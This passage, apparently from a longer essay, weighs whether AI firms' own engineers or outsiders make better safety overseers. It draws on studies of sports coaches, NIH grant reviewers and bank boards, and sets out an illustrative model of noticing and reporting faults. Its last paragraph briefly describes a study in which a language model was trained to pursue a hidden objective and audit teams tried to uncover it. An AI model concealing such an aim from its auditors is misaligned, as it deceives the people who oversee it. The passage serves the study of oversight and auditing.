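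Basketball allows a better test. In *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, Goodall, Kahn and Oswald (2011) followed 68 NBA head coaches over seven seasons. Teams won 53.3% of their games under coaches who had been all-stars (players picked for the league's annual showcase game), 48.8% under other former NBA players and 44.5% under coaches who had never played in the league. Most of the analyses adjusted for what each team spent on players, and some for lasting differences between teams. Having a former all-star as coach was associated with a winning percentage 5.9 to 11.4 points higher, or roughly five to nine more wins in an 82-game season.

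The researchers also tried to account for selection. Before the new coach arrived, teams about to hire a former player and teams about to hire someone who had never played both won between 42% and 46% of their games. Over the next few years, the first group rose to 51%, while the second fell to 41% and stayed near there. Some selection may even work against the finding, since someone who never played in the NBA presumably has to be an unusually promising coach to get the job. Excellence as a player also seemed to matter more than a long career, so a firm hoping for the same benefit would need outstanding engineers, not just people who had once shipped a product.

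But a coach wants the same thing as the players, while an overseer sometimes has to stop people from doing what they want. In the NBA, referees do that job, and very few of them ever played in the league. Hospital chief executives also run their institutions rather than check them, although the hospital index partly measures safety because it includes patients' death rates. In *Credible*, Next Big Idea Club's summary of her book, Goodall adds technology companies to the organisations that do better under experts in their core business. This is a good reason to let engineers run technology companies, but a much weaker reason to let them decide what is safe, because a company can perform very well while its products harm other people.

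### Better informed and more favourable

Grant reviewers are closer to safety overseers, because they judge other people's plans and often turn them down. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, relies on committees of working scientists to review grant applications. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, asked whether these scientists were better judges of work close to their own or merely liked it more. An earlier draft of the paper quotes one reviewer, a neurotoxicologist, as saying that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science".

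In that 2013 draft, Li analysed 93,558 applications for the NIH's main research grant between 1992 and 2005. She counted an applicant's work as close to a reviewer's if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. To rate the quality of all applications, including rejected ones, she measured how often other scientists later cited papers that the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review. Those papers came out too early for the grant to have paid for them, but they could still reflect the proposed research because applicants had usually done much of it already.

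Reviewers tend to cite good scientists, so a simple comparison would have mistaken talent for favouritism. To avoid this, Li used the fact that each committee has permanent members, who have more influence, and temporary ones. She compared applicants whom the same number of reviewers had cited, but of whom some had more permanent members among those reviewers. The two groups had very similar records. Leaving out her other adjustments, the calculation was:

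chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × closeness + d × (quality × closeness)

Closeness here depends on the permanent members who had cited the applicant. The number c measures bias, because it is how much closeness helps an application regardless of its quality. A reviewer who was merely loyal to the field would raise it. The number d measures expertise, because it is how much better the committee's decisions track quality when an influential member knows the field.

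Li found both bias and expertise. Each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding, which averaged 21%, by about half a percentage point regardless of quality. That was as much as an applicant would gain from improving the application by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees also responded to quality over 50% more strongly when a permanent member worked in the applicant's area. Li estimated that if NIH committees had treated close applicants like strangers, the research they funded would have earned 2 to 3% fewer citations. Expertise therefore outweighed bias, but not by much, and in the published article Li says only that its benefits "weakly dominate" the costs.

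Committees differed by much more than this. At the median committee, an application one standard deviation better than another had a 6.3% better chance of funding, and ignoring closeness would have reduced this advantage to 4.7%. The advantage was 13.3% at the 75th-percentile committee, but in roughly the bottom quarter of committees, better applications did worse. Some of those committees may have been favouring newcomers on purpose. Still, a funder seeking better decisions would probably gain more from finding out what the best committees did than from changing how many specialists sat on each.

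The balance Li found between expertise and bias could easily reverse in an AI firm. NIH rules already keep reviewers from judging their co-authors and close colleagues, so she measured only the mild favouritism that remained. An engineer who reviews an employer's model has a salary, shares and friends at stake. The same bias towards approval also does more harm in an AI firm, because a wrongly approved model may hurt people, whereas a wrongly approved grant wastes some money. In Li's theoretical model, once a committee knows that an adviser's bias exceeds a certain level, it stops listening to the adviser about work in the adviser's own field, which wastes the expertise.

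### When specialists are harsher

An experiment at an American medical school seems at first to contradict Li. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, had 142 researchers each score 15 of 150 short research proposals. They assigned the proposals at random and kept applicants and evaluators anonymous to each other. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a gap of 1.1 points on a ten-point scale between near and distant proposals. Boudreau and colleagues concluded that specialists noticed more of a proposal's faults. The pattern did not fit the idea that evaluators were protecting their own interests.

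Both findings can be true if expertise makes people see more faults and loyalty makes them more willing to forgive those faults. The medical school's evaluators did not know whose work they were reading, while the NIH reviewers did know and could direct funding to their own field. If this is right, a firm should get more criticism from its engineers when they review work by people and on products they have no attachment to. Engineers will know which model they built, but the firm could give one team's test results to another team without saying which model produced them.

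Conflicts of interest can also make reviewers too severe. *Community review* examines an open-science funding scheme in which most reviewers had proposals in the competition. Those with proposals gave significantly lower scores than the others. Reviewers with more expertise gave slightly higher scores, the reverse of the medical school's result, so specialists are evidently not harsher in every setting. An auditor from a rival AI laboratory would have excellent technical knowledge, but might be as biased against the product as its own engineers were in its favour.

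People may become better reviewers with practice. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, a 2026 study of 134,000 grant reviews, cites earlier research which found that people who rated many applications were both stricter and more reliable than people who rated few. This may be because funders keep inviting reliable reviewers back. But if practice improves reviewers, someone who has spent ten years judging other people's models has useful experience that most builders lack.

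### Bank directors who understood finance

The 2008 financial crisis seemed to strengthen the case for putting practitioners in charge. Many reformers blamed bank boards for having too few directors who understood finance. In *Why we need Expert Leaders*, Goodall recalls arguing with a friend about the former chief executive of HBOS, a British bank that collapsed that year. The chief executive had little experience of banking, but the friend called him "a really clever guy". Goodall asked whether the friend would let the man operate on his children.

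Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, studied the independent directors of American banks, meaning board members who are not also managers of the bank. They found that banks with more financial experts among these directors took more risk before the financial crisis. These banks performed slightly better than others before the crisis and clearly worse during it.

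In a 2010 draft, Minton and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in directors' expertise was associated with an additional loss of about 5 percentage points on a bank's shares in 2007 and 2008, when the average loss was 40%. After they adjusted for property lending and similar exposures, the link disappeared in the full sample but remained among the larger banks. Larger banks with more expert directors also entered the crisis with less capital to absorb losses.

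In a 2011 summary of the work, Minton and colleagues suggested two explanations, which they left for others to test. One is that experts were comfortable with complicated financial products and so more willing to let the bank use them. Thiokol's engineers had similarly grown used to the shuttle's damaged seals.

The other explanation is that the experts understood who would pay for the losses. Suppose a bank's shareholders have $5 million in it, and the bank makes a bet with equal chances of winning $10 million and losing $12 million. On average the bet loses $1 million. But shareholders cannot lose more than their $5 million, and if the government protects depositors, taxpayers or an insurance fund must cover the other $7 million. The shareholders therefore gain $2.5 million on average. A director who understood this, and whose duty was to the shareholders, would approve the bet, while a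 less expert director might have turned it down out of nervousness.

If that is what happened, the directors were knowledgeable but used their knowledge on behalf of shareholders who profited from risk. This is a problem for the stakes claim, because the shareholders' own investment in the bank gave them a reason to gamble with other people's money. AI firms are in a similar position if a harmful model could injure far more people than the firm could compensate. An expert overseer who answers to investors might then approve a release that an equally expert one who answers to the public would refuse. In the same draft, Minton and colleagues found that boards with more independent directors were associated with lower risk, so independence and expertise had opposite relationships to risk.

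These results are weaker evidence against builders than against financial knowledge in general. The definition of an expert included accountants, finance professors and professional investors, and only 12% of the experts were commercial bankers. Nuno Fernandes and Eliezer Fich instead measured directors' years of banking experience. Minton and colleagues described that study's results as very different from their own and attributed this to differences in the banks, the adjustments and the definition of an expert. They also warned against reading the link as cause and effect, because a bank willing to take risks may have recruited financial experts to help with complicated plans. However, they found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts to rubber-stamp their plans.

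### Risk officers with rank and pay

Another study of American banks, Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012), used an index of the strength and independence of each bank's risk management. The index took account of whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how well information about risk reached the board. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and were less exposed to extreme losses.

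None of those measures concerns what the risk officer had done before taking the job, so the finding fits the power explanation better than the credibility one. High pay may partly reflect ability, however, since a bank has to pay more for an experienced officer. Cautious leaders might also promote their risk officer and lend carefully without the promotion causing the careful lending. In an earlier version of the study, Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which rules out permanent differences in culture but not changes in the leaders' attitudes.

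Minton and colleagues found that having a chief risk officer or a risk committee made no clear difference to how risky a bank was. The two studies used different banks and measures, but together they suggest that appointing a chief risk officer does little unless the officer has high rank. Rank doesn't guarantee influence, since the risk managers at the two British banks had similar standing but unequal influence. Setting limits in advance may also help. *Risk governance* links better bank performance to boards that set out how much risk they are willing to accept.

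An outsider could easily ask the same questions of an AI firm: whether the head of safety is among its five best-paid executives, and whether the board hears from that person directly or only through the chief executive. The answers are easier to check than anyone's judgement, and in banking, researchers found that they gave some indication of which firms would get into trouble. They would not show whether an AI firm's models are safe.

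### Noticing faults and reporting them

The studies of reviewers and directors suggest that two things matter in an overseer: how many faults the person notices, and how many of those the person then reports. A simple example with invented numbers shows how they combine. Suppose a product has 100 serious faults. A builder notices 90 of them but reports only a share r of those. An outsider notices 65 and reports them all. If both raise equally many false alarms, the builder is the better overseer only when

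0.90 × r > 0.65, which means r > 0.65 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.72

A builder who keeps quiet about three in ten of the faults is therefore slightly worse than the outsider, despite knowing much more. The threshold depends heavily on how much an outsider can learn. An outsider who had spent years among the engineers might notice 80 faults, and the builder would then have to report at least 89% of what he saw to do as well. If most of the relevant knowledge is tacit and the outsider notices only 30, the builder is better as long as he reports more than a third. The assumption about false alarms probably favors the outsider, because people who know a technology well are less likely to worry about things that cannot happen.

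A builder can have a low r without being dishonest. He may have seen a fault so often that he no longer notices it, or may think it too small to justify a delay. *The Quality of Expertise* argues more generally that researchers will, on average, be too optimistic about the questions they work on, because people choose questions they expect to pay off. This holds even if people as a whole estimate the payoff correctly. The same reasoning should apply to engineers who chose to build a product.

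The firm could appoint two overseers who work separately and let either of them hold up a release. If their misses are independent, a mixed pair catches a share 1 − (1 − 0.90r) × (1 − 0.65) of the faults. The table compares the possible arrangements.

| Share the builder reports (r) | Builder alone | Outsider alone | Two builders | Two outsiders | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 36 | 65 | 59 | 88 | 78 |
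| 0.6 | 54 | 65 | 79 | 88 | 84 |
| 0.8 | 72 | 65 | 92 | 88 | 90 |
| 1.0 | 90 | 65 | 99 | 88 | 97 |

*Serious faults caught, out of 100*

On these assumptions, the mixed pair is never the best choice. Two outsiders do better when r is below 0.72 and two builders when it is above. But a firm seldom knows r, and the mixed pair does fairly well at every value in the table, while two builders may catch between 59 and 99 faults.

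The mixed pair looks better if people in similar positions tend to miss the same faults. Two engineers from one team use the same tests and have the same reasons to want a launch, and two outsiders may both lack the same knowledge. In the extreme case, the second outsider notices exactly the same faults as the first. Two outsiders then catch only 65 faults, and a mixed pair beats them even if the builder reports very little. The builder may also report more when somebody else is looking, since it is embarrassing to have kept quiet about a fault that a colleague then finds. If r rose from 0.6 to 0.8 for this reason, the mixed pair would catch 90 faults instead of 84, which is more than two independent outsiders would catch.

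The rule for stopping a release matters more than any of this. If both members had to agree before the firm held a release, a mixed pair with an r of 0.6 would catch only 35 of the 100 faults. Letting either member stop a release would delay more safe ones, however. If each raised a false alarm about one safe release in ten, the pair would hold up 19% of safe releases, against 1% if both had to agree. A firm that can resolve a false alarm with a week of extra tests should probably still let either member stop a release when the faults could injure people.

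Members of a panel also influence one another. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes field experiments in which 369 evaluators could revise their scores for research projects after seeing other people's. They were more willing to lower a score after seeing criticism than to raise it after seeing praise. Whether the other scores came from people in a similar field made no measurable difference, which is encouraging for outsiders on a mixed panel, although the evaluators were not being asked to delay their own product. The evaluators' influence on one another is also a reason to have panel members write down their findings before they meet, so that the panel can tell how many noticed a fault independently.

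Firms could replace the invented numbers for noticing faults with real ones by planting faults and recording who finds them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth could question the model but could not examine its inner workings or training data, which suggests that access can matter as much as skill. Reporting is harder to measure, because people who suspect that a fault is a test lose nothing by reporting it.
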